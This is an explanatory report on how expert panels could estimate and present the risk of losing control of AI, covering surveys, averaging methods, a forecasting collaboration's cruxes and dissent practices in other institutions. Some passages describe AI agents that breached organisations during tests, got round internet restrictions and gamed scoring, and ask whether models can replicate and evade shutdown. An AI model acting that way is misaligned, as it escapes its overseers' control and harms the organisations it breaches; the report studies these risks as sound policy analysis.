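| AI researchers (AI Impacts) | 2024 | The same | 10% |
| Institute's expert panel, slow progress | 2026 | AI kills over 10% of people within five years, by 2100 | 2% |
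| Institute's expert panel, rapid progress | 2026 | The same | 10% |

None of these figures is the probability of loss of control, which overlaps only in part with catastrophic risk.

### Who gets asked

In the 2022 tournament, AI experts and superforecasters answered the same questions and had read each other's arguments, yet the experts' median probability of an AI catastrophe was more than five times the superforecasters'. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* reports median probabilities of extinction of 3% for the experts and 0.4% for the superforecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a later project with people recruited because they disagreed. One side estimated the probability of existential catastrophe at 20% and the other at 0.12%.

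Good forecasters also disagree among themselves, so these gaps don't show that forecasters in general are less worried than specialists. In 2022, thirteen members of Samotsvety, a group of successful forecasters, put the chance that misaligned AI would take over by 2100 at 25%. The tournament's 2.13% was for mass death rather than takeover, which explains some of the difference, but probably not all of it.

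The audience at a Harvard event on existential risk from AI was more worried than either group. Before the event, they gave a mean of 50.5% on nearly the same question that AI Impacts had put to researchers. The views of staff at the leading AI companies are harder to determine. AI Impacts thinks they are underrepresented in its survey because their employers now publish less. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports on interviews with twelve current and former employees, one of whom put the chance of extinction at about half. The interviewers found people through their own contacts and admit that the group is not representative.

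A narrow spread of estimates does not prove that the respondents know more. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports the answers of 241 language models to the AI Impacts question. Their median was 10%, and the middle 90% ran from 3.5% to 15.8%, whereas the researchers' answers had run from 0% to 100%. Developers train these models on much of the same text, probably including reports of the earlier surveys, so the models' agreement adds almost no evidence.

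Some experts refuse to give a number. The newspaper Svenska Dagbladet asked 50 Nordic researchers and other experts about the chance that AI would cause extinction or a comparable loss of control over the future before 2050. According to Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof*, three mathematics professors gave 60–80%, others thought the risk was low, and a third group replied that nobody knows enough to estimate it. A panel that published only the numbers would leave out the third group's view, which may be the most important one for a minister to hear.

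### Ten experts and three averages

Suppose a panel asks ten experts to estimate the chance of a catastrophic loss of control by 2100, and they answer 0.01, 0.1, 0.1, 0.5, 1, 3, 5, 10, 20 and 50 per cent. The panel could summarise these estimates in several ways.

The ten answers add up to 89.71, and dividing by ten gives a *mean* of about 9.0%. The *median* is 2.0%, halfway between the fifth and sixth answers, 1% and 3%.

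To calculate the *geometric mean of odds*, which some forecasters prefer, the panel first turns each probability *p* into odds, *p* ÷ (1 − *p*). A probability of 20%, for example, becomes 0.2 ÷ 0.8, or 0.25. The ten odds are roughly 0.0001, 0.001, 0.001, 0.005, 0.0101, 0.0309, 0.0526, 0.111, 0.25 and 1. Their product is about 2.3 × 10⁻¹⁹, and its tenth root is 0.0137. The panel then turns these odds back into a probability by calculating 0.0137 ÷ (1 + 0.0137), which gives about 1.35%.

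A minister would therefore hear that the risk is 9%, 2% or 1.35%, from the same ten people. The minister might consider emergency powers if the figure were 9%, but might fund research and ask for another report next year if it were 1.35%.

Each average reflects an assumption about the experts. The mean makes sense if each expert is equally likely to be right and the minister cannot tell which one is. But the 50% answer makes up more than half of the total, and without it the mean drops to 4.4%. The median ignores how extreme the extreme answers are, so it would stay at 2.0% even if the highest answer were 99%. The geometric mean suits experts who each hold a separate piece of the evidence, but very low answers affect it strongly, and a single answer of zero would reduce it to zero. If the lowest answer had been 0.0001% instead of 0.01%, the geometric mean would have fallen from 1.35% to about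 0.86%, although hardly anyone can tell a chance of one in ten thousand from one in a million.

The minister would learn from the full list that the highest estimate is 5,000 times the lowest, that six of the ten experts put the risk at 1% or more, and that three put it at 10% or more. The estimates don't cluster around 9% or 1.35%. Someone who would pay for a safety measure at any risk of 1% or more can go ahead, because all three averages and six of the ten experts put the risk at least that high. For a costly measure that is worthwhile only above 5%, the decision would depend on which average the minister used, so the minister ought to find out why the experts differ instead of trusting any of the three.

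One reader of Hanania argued that a 2% and a 17% chance of extinction warrant much the same policy, since both are far too high. That is true of measures whose burdens are small compared with the danger, but most political arguments are about measures that impose large burdens.

Publishing every forecaster's estimate is easy. Samotsvety (2024) did so for the chance of a severe natural pandemic within ten years, listing six forecasts (10%, 21.6%, 24%, 25%, 28% and 30%) along with the range and a geometric mean of 22%. The mean is a fair summary here because no estimate is far from it.

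### The case against using the numbers

Narayanan and Kapoor argue in a 2024 essay, *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, that governments should not act on estimates of the chance that AI will cause human extinction. Forecasters have only their personal judgement to go on, because there are no past cases of extinction by AI and no theory from which to calculate its chance. Insurers, by contrast, can work out probabilities from past accidents, and astronomers can calculate an asteroid's path from physics. Narayanan and Kapoor add that a government which restricts what people may do owes them reasons they can examine, and that someone else's hunch does not meet this standard.

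Very low probabilities are almost impossible to check, even when a forecaster has a good record on ordinary questions. As Astral Codex Ten points out, if humanity survives to 2100, people still won't know whether 0.4% or 3% was the better estimate of extinction. A common scoring rule, which squares the gap between a forecast and what happened, would give these two forecasts penalties of 0.000016 and 0.0009 on a scale from 0 to 1. That difference is too small to reward careful thought. Telling the two kinds of forecaster apart would take hundreds of comparable questions.

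Defenders of numerical estimates reply that a minister cannot avoid judging the probability, because allowing or banning the release of a powerful AI system implies a view on whether the risk is low enough. A written estimate at least lets others challenge that view. This is a good reason for ministers to state their assumptions, but it doesn't make the experts' estimates reliable.

The better reply to Narayanan and Kapoor's objection is that the estimates measure opinion. A panel that publishes "our ten members' estimates run from 0.01% to 50%" is accurately reporting what its members think, whatever the actual risk, and readers can see from the range that the experts do not know. The objection applies fully when an official multiplies the 9% average by eight billion lives and presents the result as the expected number of deaths, but much less when a panel only lists its members' estimates.

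Granger Morgan, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University who has run elicitations for decades, gives similar advice in *Use (and abuse) of expert elicitation in support of decision making for public policy* (2014). He warns against using elicitation as a cheap substitute for research, and against combining the answers of experts who rely on different theories of how the world works. An AI panel could follow the second warning by printing the answers separately. The first is harder to follow because Morgan expects experts to draw on an established body of knowledge, as the ice-sheet specialists did, and there is very little such knowledge about loss of control.

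### People who do not answer

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined an invitation to the 2023 survey after reading the questions. He objected that many of them took the "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective", as Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports. If other sceptics did the same, the published figures are too high. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), which surveyed 111 AI experts, acknowledges the same possible bias.

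In the latest AI Impacts survey, 51% of 1,489 people, or about 760, gave at least a 10% chance of extinction or disempowerment. That is under 4% of the addresses AI Impacts wrote to. Some of the researchers who didn't reply must also be worried, since most people ignore surveys because they are busy. Worried researchers may have been more likely to respond, but so may those who are optimistic about their field. The survey therefore shows that many AI researchers take the danger seriously, but it cannot establish what share of the profession does.

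Karanam's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* describes a University College London survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers. Portfolio reports that only 3% named existential risk as their main concern in an open question. This is compatible with the AI Impacts results, because a researcher can put the chance of extinction at 10% and still worry more about disinformation, which she sees every day. In the AI Impacts survey, 83% thought the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, against 46% for a powerful AI with badly chosen goals.

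A government panel has an advantage over pollsters because it can ask all its members and publish how many refused to answer. Its figures would then account for every member, even if the panel did not represent the field.

### Forecasters surprised by AI

Forecasters have often underestimated AI progress. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%, to the AI advances that later took place, according to Longterm Wiki's *Forecasting Research Institute*. In *Forecasting biosecurity risks from LLMs*, 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity estimated the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths. Their median estimate was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI matched expert teams on a virology test. Most did not expect AI to do so before 2030, but tests suggested that a model already had by the time the study came out. More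 recently, the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* concluded from benchmark scores that its median expert was substantially underestimating progress.

The record includes some fairly accurate forecasts. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found the median forecast about right on two benchmarks and fairly close on two others. On a fifth, which measures hacking skills, forecasters were 20 percentage points too low. Some of them hadn't extended the existing trend, and some had expected companies to withhold high scores.

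These errors concern AI's capabilities, and experts who underestimated those did not necessarily underestimate the danger, because safety methods may also have improved faster than expected. But where experts have given separate estimates for slow and rapid progress, as the institute's panel did in 2026, readers can correct for the error themselves. A minister who had assumed slow progress, and so a 2% chance of catastrophe by 2100, might now consider rapid progress, with its 10% chance, equally likely. Averaging the two gives 6%. This is only a rough guide, because it leaves out rates of progress between the two and combines medians as if they came from one person, but it shows how much the estimated danger depends on the pace of AI progress.

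### Why the government panels have not used it

None of the four government AI panels has published a formal elicitation of the chance of losing control of AI. Only the International AI Safety Report has come close to explaining why. Its 2024 edition stated that researchers had no agreed method for estimating the likelihood and that opinions could not replace research. That is a sound reason not to present an elicited number as a measurement, but a weaker reason for leaving the numbers out, since the edition summarised the same opinions in words.

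The writers don't object to the technique itself, since the 2026 edition uses forecasts developed with the Forecasting Research Institute, but only for the pace of AI progress and not for loss of control. The UN panel cited a survey with numerical forecasts for the economy but nothing similar for loss of control. Its published record doesn't show whether members considered asking each other for estimates, and with about six weeks to write the report, they would have had little time to do it properly. There is no public sign that the EU or California panel considered asking members for estimates.

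Publicity may also discourage panels from giving numerical estimates. If one member of a 40-person government panel put the chance of catastrophe at 50%, journalists would probably put that figure in the headlines and leave out the other 39. Members could give their estimates anonymously, as participants in Delphi studies do, but readers would then be unable to check whether the highest numbers came from people with a stake in the answer.

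A panel could start with questions that will be resolved before its next report, such as whether an AI agent will disable its monitoring in a specified test. After a few editions, it would have a record of which members had predicted well and enough test questions to try Cooke's method. It could publish members' estimates for the larger question alongside that record, without averaging them, and say how many members declined to give one.

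## Identifying the questions that divide experts

A minister who receives ten estimates between 0.01% and 50% can see that the experts disagree, but she doesn't know what research to fund or which events should worry or reassure her. If the panel added that its highest and lowest estimates differ mainly because members disagree about whether AI systems will soon be able to copy themselves and evade shutdown, she could pay for tests of that ability and follow the results.

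A question like this is called a crux. An event that may or may not happen before the catastrophe is a crux for an expert if she would give the catastrophe a different probability depending on whether the event happened. A useful crux must also be uncertain. An expert might say that a war between AI systems would greatly raise her estimate of the risk, but if she is sure that no such war is coming, she will learn almost nothing by waiting to see.

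Looking for cruxes can also reveal which popular arguments are irrelevant. Experts who write down in advance what they would conclude from an event will find it harder to explain the event away.

### One answer, two estimates

A person's overall estimate combines two cases, one in which C happens and one in which it doesn't:

P(X) = P(C) × P(X | C) + P(not C) × P(X | not C)

P(X | C) is the probability of X if C happens. Suppose that two experts give these figures:

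| | Worried expert | Sceptic |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of C | 40% | 5% |
| Chance of X if C happens | 35% | 1% |
| Chance of X if C doesn't happen | 10% | 0.05% |
| Overall chance of X | 20% | about 0.1% |

The worried expert's total is 0.4 × 0.35 + 0.6 × 0.10 = 0.20. The sceptic's is 0.05 × 0.01 + 0.95 × 0.0005 = 0.000975.

If C happens, the worried expert's estimate nearly doubles and the sceptic's rises tenfold. The gap between them widens from 20 to 34 percentage points, but the ratio of their estimates falls from about 200 to 35, so whether they have moved closer depends on the measure. For a minister weighing a costly precaution, the gap in points usually matters more, because the expected harm is proportional to the probability. If C doesn't happen, the gap shrinks to about 10 points and the ratio stays at about 200.

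The worried expert should expect the gap to average 0.4 × 34 + 0.6 × 9.95, or about 19.6 points, once the answer is known. That is almost no narrowing. The sceptic, who thinks C unlikely, should expect 0.05 × 34 + 0.95 × 9.95, or about 11.2 points. The results differ because people cannot consistently expect their own estimates to move in a particular direction (if they did, they should move them now), so each expert expects any convergence to come from the other's estimate moving.

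### Eight weeks of argument

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute tried to find the cruxes of the dispute through an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to identify what evidence would settle the matter. It recruited 11 sceptics and 11 people worried about AI (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, 2024). Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters and two were specialists, and all had put the risk of extinction from AI below 1% in the institute's 2022 tournament. The worried participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject. Many of them had been recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the project.

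The question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The researchers defined this much more strictly than a catastrophe that causes mass death. Humanity had to die out, or its population or economy had to collapse to a tiny fraction of today's size and stay there for a million years.

The participants read background material, argued on an online forum and met in pairs for video calls, where they had to summarise each other's views before proposing cruxes. About 35 of the calls had a moderator. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median worried participant spent 31. The participants and researchers produced about 250 ideas, and the researchers turned the best into 33 questions worth a ten-minute forecast each. Four questions got about an hour each.

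By the end, the sceptics' median estimate had risen from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the worried participants' median had fallen from 25% to 20%. The debate contributed little even to this small convergence. Six worried participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said this was because of how politicians and the public had begun to respond to AI after the release of the language model GPT-4 that spring.

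Misunderstanding doesn't explain the result well either. In a closing survey, each side summarised the other's best arguments in terms close to the other's own. One exception, which a reader pointed out in a comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's online summary, was that the sceptics left out the worried group's first argument, that humanity's survival requires many things to go right.

### The questions they found

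Rosenberg and colleagues scored each question in two ways. Its *value of information* is how much one person expects to learn from the answer. Its *value of discrimination* is how much the answer should narrow or widen the disagreement between two people. Participants gave the chance of C and the chance of X if C happened, and the researchers calculated the remaining figure from the formula.

| Event by 2030 | Worried: chance of event | Worried: risk if it happens / if not | Sceptics: chance of event | Sceptics: risk if it happens / if not |
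|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testers find that leading models can replicate, acquire resources and evade deactivation | 25% | 25% / 22.8% | 1% | 1% / 0.1% |
| At least three of five named safety researchers halve their estimate of the risk | 20% | 6% / 32.4% | 3% | 0.1% / 0.1% |
| The median superforecaster puts extinction from AI at 5% or more | 30% | 28% / 16.7% | 5% | 1% / 0.02% |
| Developers try to disable a costly AI system after it seeks power | 30% | 30% / 17.8% | 5% | 0.2% / 0.12% |
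| The US government requires tests before AI systems are deployed | 80% | 21% / 21% | 10% | 0.1% / 0.1% |

(Each figure is a separate median, so a row need not fit the formula exactly.)

The first question was expected to do the most to bring the camps together. It asked whether METR (then called ARC Evals), which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find all three abilities. Of the 121 possible pairs of a sceptic and a worried participant, 49 would expect this question to reduce their disagreement by 2030 more than any other question would.

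The reduction was still small. Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate it with a typical pair, Blake and Yael, who put the risk at 0.2% and 22.9%. If testers found the abilities, Blake's estimate would rise to 0.22% and Yael's to 30.5%, so they would disagree more. If testers didn't, Yael's would fall to 19.4% and Blake's would hardly move. After weighting the two outcomes, the researchers expected the gap of 22.7 points to shrink by 1.2 points, or about 5%. The convergence would come mainly from worried people lowering their estimates a little if years passed without testers finding the abilities.

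The answers to some questions would affect the two camps differently. If prominent safety researchers became much less worried, so would the worried group, but the median sceptic's estimate would not change. One sceptic said these researchers did not convince him now, so he saw no reason to follow them later. The sceptics would learn most from a change of mind among superforecasters, since each camp trusted people who reasoned as it did.

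Several questions that dominate public debate mattered very little. The median member of each group would not change their view of the danger on learning that American economic growth had sped up or that the law required AI systems to be tested before deployment. This doesn't show that testing is useless, because participants were saying what they would infer from the existence of such a law, which might both reduce the danger and indicate that it had grown.

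No single question closed much of the gap, partly because seven years of evidence can resolve only part of a disagreement about the rest of a century. The sceptics' low estimates also limit how much they can expect to change their minds. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% can't consistently give more than a one-in-ten chance to later raising it to 1% or higher, because those cases alone would push the present estimate above 0.1%. The participants may also have missed better questions. The researchers didn't ask what people would conclude if several surprising things happened together, so the 5% is the effect of one answer, not of everything the world might learn by 2030.

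The individual figures can also change substantially with the time participants spend on a question. One question was whether AI systems would kill large and growing numbers of people in two separate events. When the worried participants spent ten minutes on it, their median estimate of the risk if such events occurred was 37%. When they spent about an hour, it was 17%, lower than their starting estimate. A panel that copied the method should choose fewer questions and give members longer to think about each one.

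### How soon, and who has to prove it

Both camps thought it very likely that by 2100 AI would outperform people at more than 95% of economically relevant mental work, with a median of 90% among the sceptics and 88% in the worried group. On the risk of disaster, they were closer about the distant future than about this century. Over the next thousand years, the worried group gave a 40% chance, and the sceptics 30%, to a wider set of disasters that included extinction, the loss of half the world's population and a collapse in people's well-being.

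| Period | Worried group | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |

The sceptics also expected trouble from AI, but later than the worried participants did. The median worried participant expected AI to displace people as the main force shaping the future in 2045. The median sceptic answered 2450, and three sceptics answered "never". The sceptics expected a long tail of tasks that still need people, slow progress in robotics and slow adoption. A government can gather evidence on these expectations, which partly concern the next ten or twenty years, but it can learn much less about the year 2450.

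The other lasting difference concerned the burden of proof. Both camps accepted that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, but they disagreed about which claim was extraordinary. The sceptics thought it was the claim that humans, who have survived for hundreds of thousands of years, will be gone by 2100, because many things would all have to go wrong. The worried group found it more extraordinary to claim that people could go on living safely beside something cleverer than themselves. They argued that this would require a long series of things to go right, and pointed out that many large mammals died out after humans arrived.

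One reader of the institute's summary suggested that worried people rely on long theoretical arguments because they are predicting a break with history, which leaves them more to explain. Another replied that long arguments about the future are usually wrong, whatever the reason for making them, and that failing to persuade good forecasters is a strong sign that the argument for catastrophic AI risk is too weak. The second reader has a point that long arguments deserve less confidence. But a record of forecasting events a year or two ahead is weak evidence of who is right on a question that has no precedent. The researchers themselves note that nobody has shown they can forecast technology well over such long periods.

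*Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (2025), a peer-reviewed account of the project, refers in its subtitle to the "limits of adversarial collaboration". The project's 22 participants were chosen because they disagreed, so the result may not hold for a panel whose members' views are spread more evenly.

### Do sceptics know the arguments?

Severin Field surveyed 111 people for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, asking how far they agreed with nine common claims about AI safety and how well they knew some of the field's basic ideas. About two thirds of the respondents were academics, and fewer than a dozen were safety researchers.

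Their answers formed two clusters. People in one saw AI as a controllable tool. They tended to think that future systems would have no goals of their own, that people could always turn off a badly behaved one, and that others overstate the risk of catastrophe. People in the other cluster saw AI as an agent that might escape control, and expected advanced systems to develop a drive for self-preservation.

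Field's breakdown by profession helps show where the main disagreement lies. On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), safety researchers and academics were fairly close on whether drives for self-preservation would emerge, averaging 3.7 and 3.4 respectively. They were much further apart on whether people could always switch off a misbehaving system (1.3 and 2.9) and on whether human-level AI was too far away to worry about (1.9 and 3.2). These averages are rough because there were so few safety researchers. But if they are right, a panel would learn more by testing whether oversight works than by further debating whether AI would develop drives for self-preservation.

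Many respondents didn't know the relevant concepts. A third had never heard of the alignment problem (how to get AI systems to pursue the goals people intend) or knew it only by name. Sixty-three percent knew as little about instrumental convergence, the idea behind Hinton's warning that AI systems will seek survival and control. (The 63% comes from Field's table, which separates the concepts and is probably more reliable than his abstract. He states in the abstract that only 21% of respondents had heard of the term, which is hard to reconcile with the table.) The least worried respondents were the least familiar with such ideas.

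Field concludes that advocates of AI safety should begin by explaining their concepts. That would be worthwhile, but it might not change many minds. The sceptics in the adversarial collaboration spent a median of 80 hours on the subject and learned the arguments well enough to repeat them, yet their views barely changed. People who are already worried may also be the ones who choose to read about AI safety, in which case their worry explains their knowledge. Field recruited most of his safety researchers from the Cambridge fellowship programme he belonged to, and they were a little less familiar than other respondents with some standard machine learning ideas.

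### What opponents agree will happen first

In April 2025 two widely read publications gave opposite accounts of AI's future. Narayanan and Kapoor's essay described AI as a normal technology, while *AI 2027* presented a scenario in which AI systems take over AI research and progress then accelerates rapidly. That November, writers from both sides published a joint statement, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025).

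Kapoor and colleagues agreed on more than their readers might have expected. They regard AI as a normal, tool-like technology until much stronger AI exists, if it ever does. According to a published abstract of their statement, they expect AI systems to reach top scores on existing benchmarks by about 2028, but they don't think this will mean the systems can do the corresponding jobs. They expect that, until at least 2029, the systems will still fail at some routine tasks and be unsuitable where errors are intolerable.

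Because both sides expect the same things until 2028 or 2029, officials can plan for the next few years on shared assumptions. But seeing those things happen won't show which side is right. Neither high benchmark scores in 2027 nor an AI system that mishandles an expense claim would help decide between *AI 2027* and Narayanan and Kapoor. Officials need other evidence for that, above all whether AI speeds up AI research itself.

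*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* lists six points of dispute. It comes from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, some of whose members helped write *AI 2027*. Four of the disputes concern how the world works: whether advanced AI will spread slowly, whether progress has built-in speed limits, whether superintelligence is a coherent and possible thing, and whether restricting an AI system is enough if its goals are wrong. A panel could turn at least the first two into questions with dates. The other two concern whether governments should set aside risks that are speculative or not yet immediate. No measurement will settle those, because they are about how much evidence a government should demand before it acts.

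In their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor explain why a middle ground between the two accounts is hard to find, and observe that people committed to one worldview struggle to understand another. A panel that compromised between the two accounts might therefore describe a future that neither side expects.

### What 2026 tested

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Later that month, Anthropic reported that its models had breached three organisations during tests. In September, OpenAI reported that an agent in training had got round restrictions on its internet access.

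Of the 2023 questions, the one about developers trying to disable an AI system after it seeks power most closely matches the July breach. Participants had agreed on a list of behaviours that would count as seeking power, including carrying out cyberattacks autonomously and evading developers' attempts to restrain the system. The breach seems to fit part of this description. It is less clear whether stopping the agents counts as disabling the system, or how autonomous the attack was, given that the agents had been told to hack a different target.

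If everyone counted the incident as a "yes", then by their own figures the median sceptic would raise their estimate of the risk from 0.12% to 0.2%, and the median worried participant from 18% to 30%. They would end up further apart in percentage points, even though both had changed their estimates as they said they would.

The strongest crux of 2023 was whether testers would find that models could replicate themselves, acquire resources and avoid deactivation outside the laboratory. Breaking into a company is, at most, evidence that they can acquire resources. METR, the organisation named in that question, investigated the breach and reported in August that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test was scored. That looks more like extreme cheating in an exam than an attempt to gain power, although worried researchers have long argued that such cheating can lead to power-seeking.

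People can also read the events as ordinary security failures, in which companies put hacking programs in a badly sealed test environment and the programs behaved as expected. Anthropic's description of its tests as misconfigured fits that reading. A second reading is that the agents treated the limits of their assignment as obstacles, and that more capable agents will overcome better barriers. If configuration was the main fault, such incidents should become rare once companies repair their test environments; otherwise, they should continue. OpenAI's September disclosure slightly favours the second reading, but one more incident within a few months is too little evidence to settle the question.

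In 2023, some worried participants said that finding dangerous abilities would reassure them, because it would mean testers were catching problems in time. The July breach is less reassuring, because OpenAI identified its own agents as the likely attackers only on 20 July, four days after Hugging Face disclosed the attack.

Establishing who changed their mind is much harder. The large surveys published in 2026 cannot show this because respondents answered before the breach. Public statements are a poor substitute, since someone who was already worried can call the breach a vindication, and a sceptic can call it a misconfiguration, without either changing their mind. The 22 participants of 2023 recorded their estimates and what they would conclude from later events, so asking them again would be an inexpensive and informative test.

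### Late answers and disputed questions

Evidence that would resolve a crux can come too late to be useful to a government. The sceptics' estimate would have risen more than tenfold, to 1.3%, if AI systems had killed large and increasing numbers of people in two separate events, but a minister who waited for that evidence would have failed to prevent the disaster. Early signs are more useful to her but persuade fewer people. A list of cruxes doesn't remove this evidence dilemma, but she can use it to see how much less persuasive an early sign would be.

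Experts may also disagree about which questions to ask. The worried group learned most from questions about safety research, and the sceptics from questions about lethal technology and demonstrated misbehaviour. A chair who chose only one kind would bias the exercise from the start. The easiest remedy is to let each side choose half the questions. The panel would also have to agree in advance on who decides whether an event has happened. One worried participant complained that his forecasts on a question about AI systems' sub-goals depended so heavily on who was judging that they were "essentially meaningless".

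Experts may draw opposite conclusions from the same clear event. The researchers asked what participants would conclude if the world economy grew by more than 15% in a single year before 2070. Ten of the 22 said the risk of catastrophe would be higher, because AI would have become very powerful. Eight said it would be lower, because people would evidently have kept such powerful AI under control. Four saw no difference. A government that monitored growth as a warning sign would need to know about this disagreement, which a bare list of indicators would not show.

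Some disputes would remain even if experts agreed on all the facts. One sceptic in the project wrote, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk." He might support the same precautions as someone whose estimate was 25%, while another person who also put the risk at 1% might accept it in exchange for faster medical research. In *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates*, a paper from the research organisation RAND, Predd, Baker and colleagues (2026) therefore start from what people want to achieve. They argue that humanity needs a way of living with AI in which people keep meaningful control over their lives, and enough stability between rival powers to build it. Governments can work towards both without agreeing on a probability, but they would still need to consider their estimates of the risk when deciding how much to give up for these goals.

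### A map that no official panel has drawn

None of the four government AI panels has published a map of cruxes that shows how much each answer would change its members' estimates. The International AI Safety Report came closest in 2025, when it made its conclusion about the next several years depend on the pace of AI progress. That identifies the pace as a crux, but it doesn't show whether a sceptic would put the risk at 1% or 30% if progress turned out to be extremely rapid.

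A panel could draw such a map without holding another eight-week debate. The two sides might nominate five questions each, all about events that will either happen or not within two or three years. Every member would then estimate the overall risk, the chance of each event, and what the risk would be if that event happened. The panel could calculate the rest with the formula. At an hour per question, this would take each member ten hours. The panel could publish the answers anonymously, with a sentence from each member on how they would interpret each event.

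The result would show a minister which research might narrow the dispute and which would interest only one side. It would also identify members who wouldn't change their estimates whatever the answer. Some may be certain, while others may object to the standard of proof or to putting numbers on the danger at all. A panel can't resolve their disagreement with a test, but it can let them state it under their own names.

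## Votes and signed dissents

In appeal courts, the majority decides the case, and judges who disagree publish signed dissents. Some expert bodies also publish vote counts.

The right to dissent helps both sides of a divided panel. A member who knows her objection will be published has less reason to give in, and the majority doesn't have to soften a sentence until every objector accepts it. The UN's AI panel asks its members only for broad agreement and reports no votes. If it had voted, 30 of its 40 members might have put a probability on loss of control, and the other ten might have explained why they refused.

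Signed votes and dissents also leave a record that people can check. If a panel decides by 12 votes to 3 that a model is safe to release and the model then causes harm, readers can look up who objected and whether they foresaw the problem. One correct dissent may be luck, but a record of many votes shows whose judgement has been reliable.

### Drug committees and the Bank of England

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) consults committees of outside doctors, statisticians and patient representatives on difficult decisions about which medicines companies may sell. Committee members used to vote in turn, so the last to speak knew how their colleagues had voted. Members now vote simultaneously, as the agency advised in 2008. Staff then announce how each member voted, and each member gives reasons. The reasons matter because members may reject a drug on different grounds. If one thinks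 the trial was too small and another thinks the side effects are too severe, the company can answer only the first objection with a larger trial.

The agency usually follows the vote, but it doesn't have to. Zhang, Schwartz and Ross (2019) found that it went against about 22% of committees' recommendations between 2008 and 2015. Daval, Teng and colleagues (2023) found that from 2010 to 2021 it granted approval after 97% of favourable votes but refused it after only 67% of unfavourable ones.

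In November 2020, ten of the 11 members of an FDA advisory panel voted that one successful trial could not serve as the main evidence for aducanumab, a drug for Alzheimer's disease, and the eleventh was uncertain. The FDA approved the drug the following June, and three panel members resigned. The vote didn't bind the agency, but it prevented anyone from claiming that the advisers had supported the decision.

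A nine-member committee at the Bank of England sets interest rates by majority vote, and the Bank publishes each member's vote with the decision. In August 2005 the committee outvoted the governor, Mervyn King, and the Bank continued to operate normally. An AI panel whose chair has a well-known position, as Yoshua Bengio does, might gain credibility if its members could outvote the chair.

A final vote count can leave out what members preferred, as the committee's vote in August 2025 shows. Four members wanted to cut the rate by a quarter of a point, four wanted to leave it alone, and one wanted to cut it by half a point. No option had a majority, so they voted again, and the ninth member settled for the smaller cut. The final result was 5–4, and readers know that one of the five preferred a larger cut only because the Bank published both rounds.

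Economists can compare these votes with inflation a year or two later. Votes on whether people will lose control of AI by 2100 could not be checked that soon, but a panel could also vote on shorter-term questions whose answers can be checked.

### The October 2002 estimate on Iraq

American intelligence agencies write joint assessments called National Intelligence Estimates. They don't decide the contents by a simple vote. An agency that rejects a conclusion can register an alternative view under its own name in a footnote or a box.

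In September 2002, Democratic senators asked for an estimate of Iraq's weapons before Congress decided whether to authorise a war. Such documents normally take months, but the intelligence agencies finished this one, which ran to more than 90 pages, in about three weeks, on 1 October. They concluded that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and would probably have a nuclear weapon within the decade if nobody stopped it.

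The State Department's Bureau of Intelligence and Research disputed the nuclear part. It accepted that Saddam Hussein wanted nuclear weapons and was making at least a limited effort to acquire the means to build them. But it saw no compelling case that he had restarted a full programme, and refused to predict when he might have a bomb.

Much of the dispute concerned aluminium tubes that Iraq had tried to buy. Most agencies believed the tubes were for centrifuges, which enrich uranium. Specialists at the Department of Energy thought they were poorly suited to enrichment, and the bureau agreed with the specialists that Iraq more likely wanted them for artillery rockets. The Energy Department still thought, for other reasons, that Iraq was reviving its nuclear programme. The bureau also called claims that Iraq had sought uranium in Africa "highly dubious".

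Only part of this dissent was hard to find, although people often describe it as buried. The key judgements, a summary of about five pages, referred readers to the bureau's view in the opening paragraph and set it out in a box at the end. The comment on African uranium was much harder to find because it appeared in an annex on the tubes, about 60 pages after the passage it disputed.

On 4 October the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) published an unclassified paper on the same subject that left out the bureau's dissent. The paper stated that most specialists thought the tubes were for enriching uranium, while "some" thought they were for conventional weapons. Readers could not tell that the doubters included the government's own experts on centrifuges.

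Members of Congress could read the classified version, but the Washington Post, citing congressional aides, reported in 2004 that no more than six senators and a handful of representatives had read past the summary. Both chambers authorised the war on 10 and 11 October 2002. In January 2003 President Bush repeated the claim about African uranium in his State of the Union address. White House officials admitted that July that neither he nor Condoleezza Rice, his national security adviser, had read the whole estimate or its comment that the claim was dubious. Bush apparently knew about the dispute over the tubes, however, since National Journal reported in 2006 that a one-page summary written for him had mentioned it.

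The Iraq Survey Group, which searched the country after the invasion, reported in 2004 that it had found no stockpiles of chemical or biological weapons and no concerted effort to restart the nuclear programme after 1991. The Senate Intelligence Committee concluded the same year that US intelligence agencies had overstated most of their major judgements or lacked the intelligence to support them. In 2005 a presidential commission called the agencies "dead wrong in almost all" of their pre-war judgements about Iraq's weapons.

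A right to dissent does not protect a group from a mistake that all its members make. The bureau came closest to the truth about Iraq's nuclear programme, but it did not dissent from the mistaken judgement that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons.
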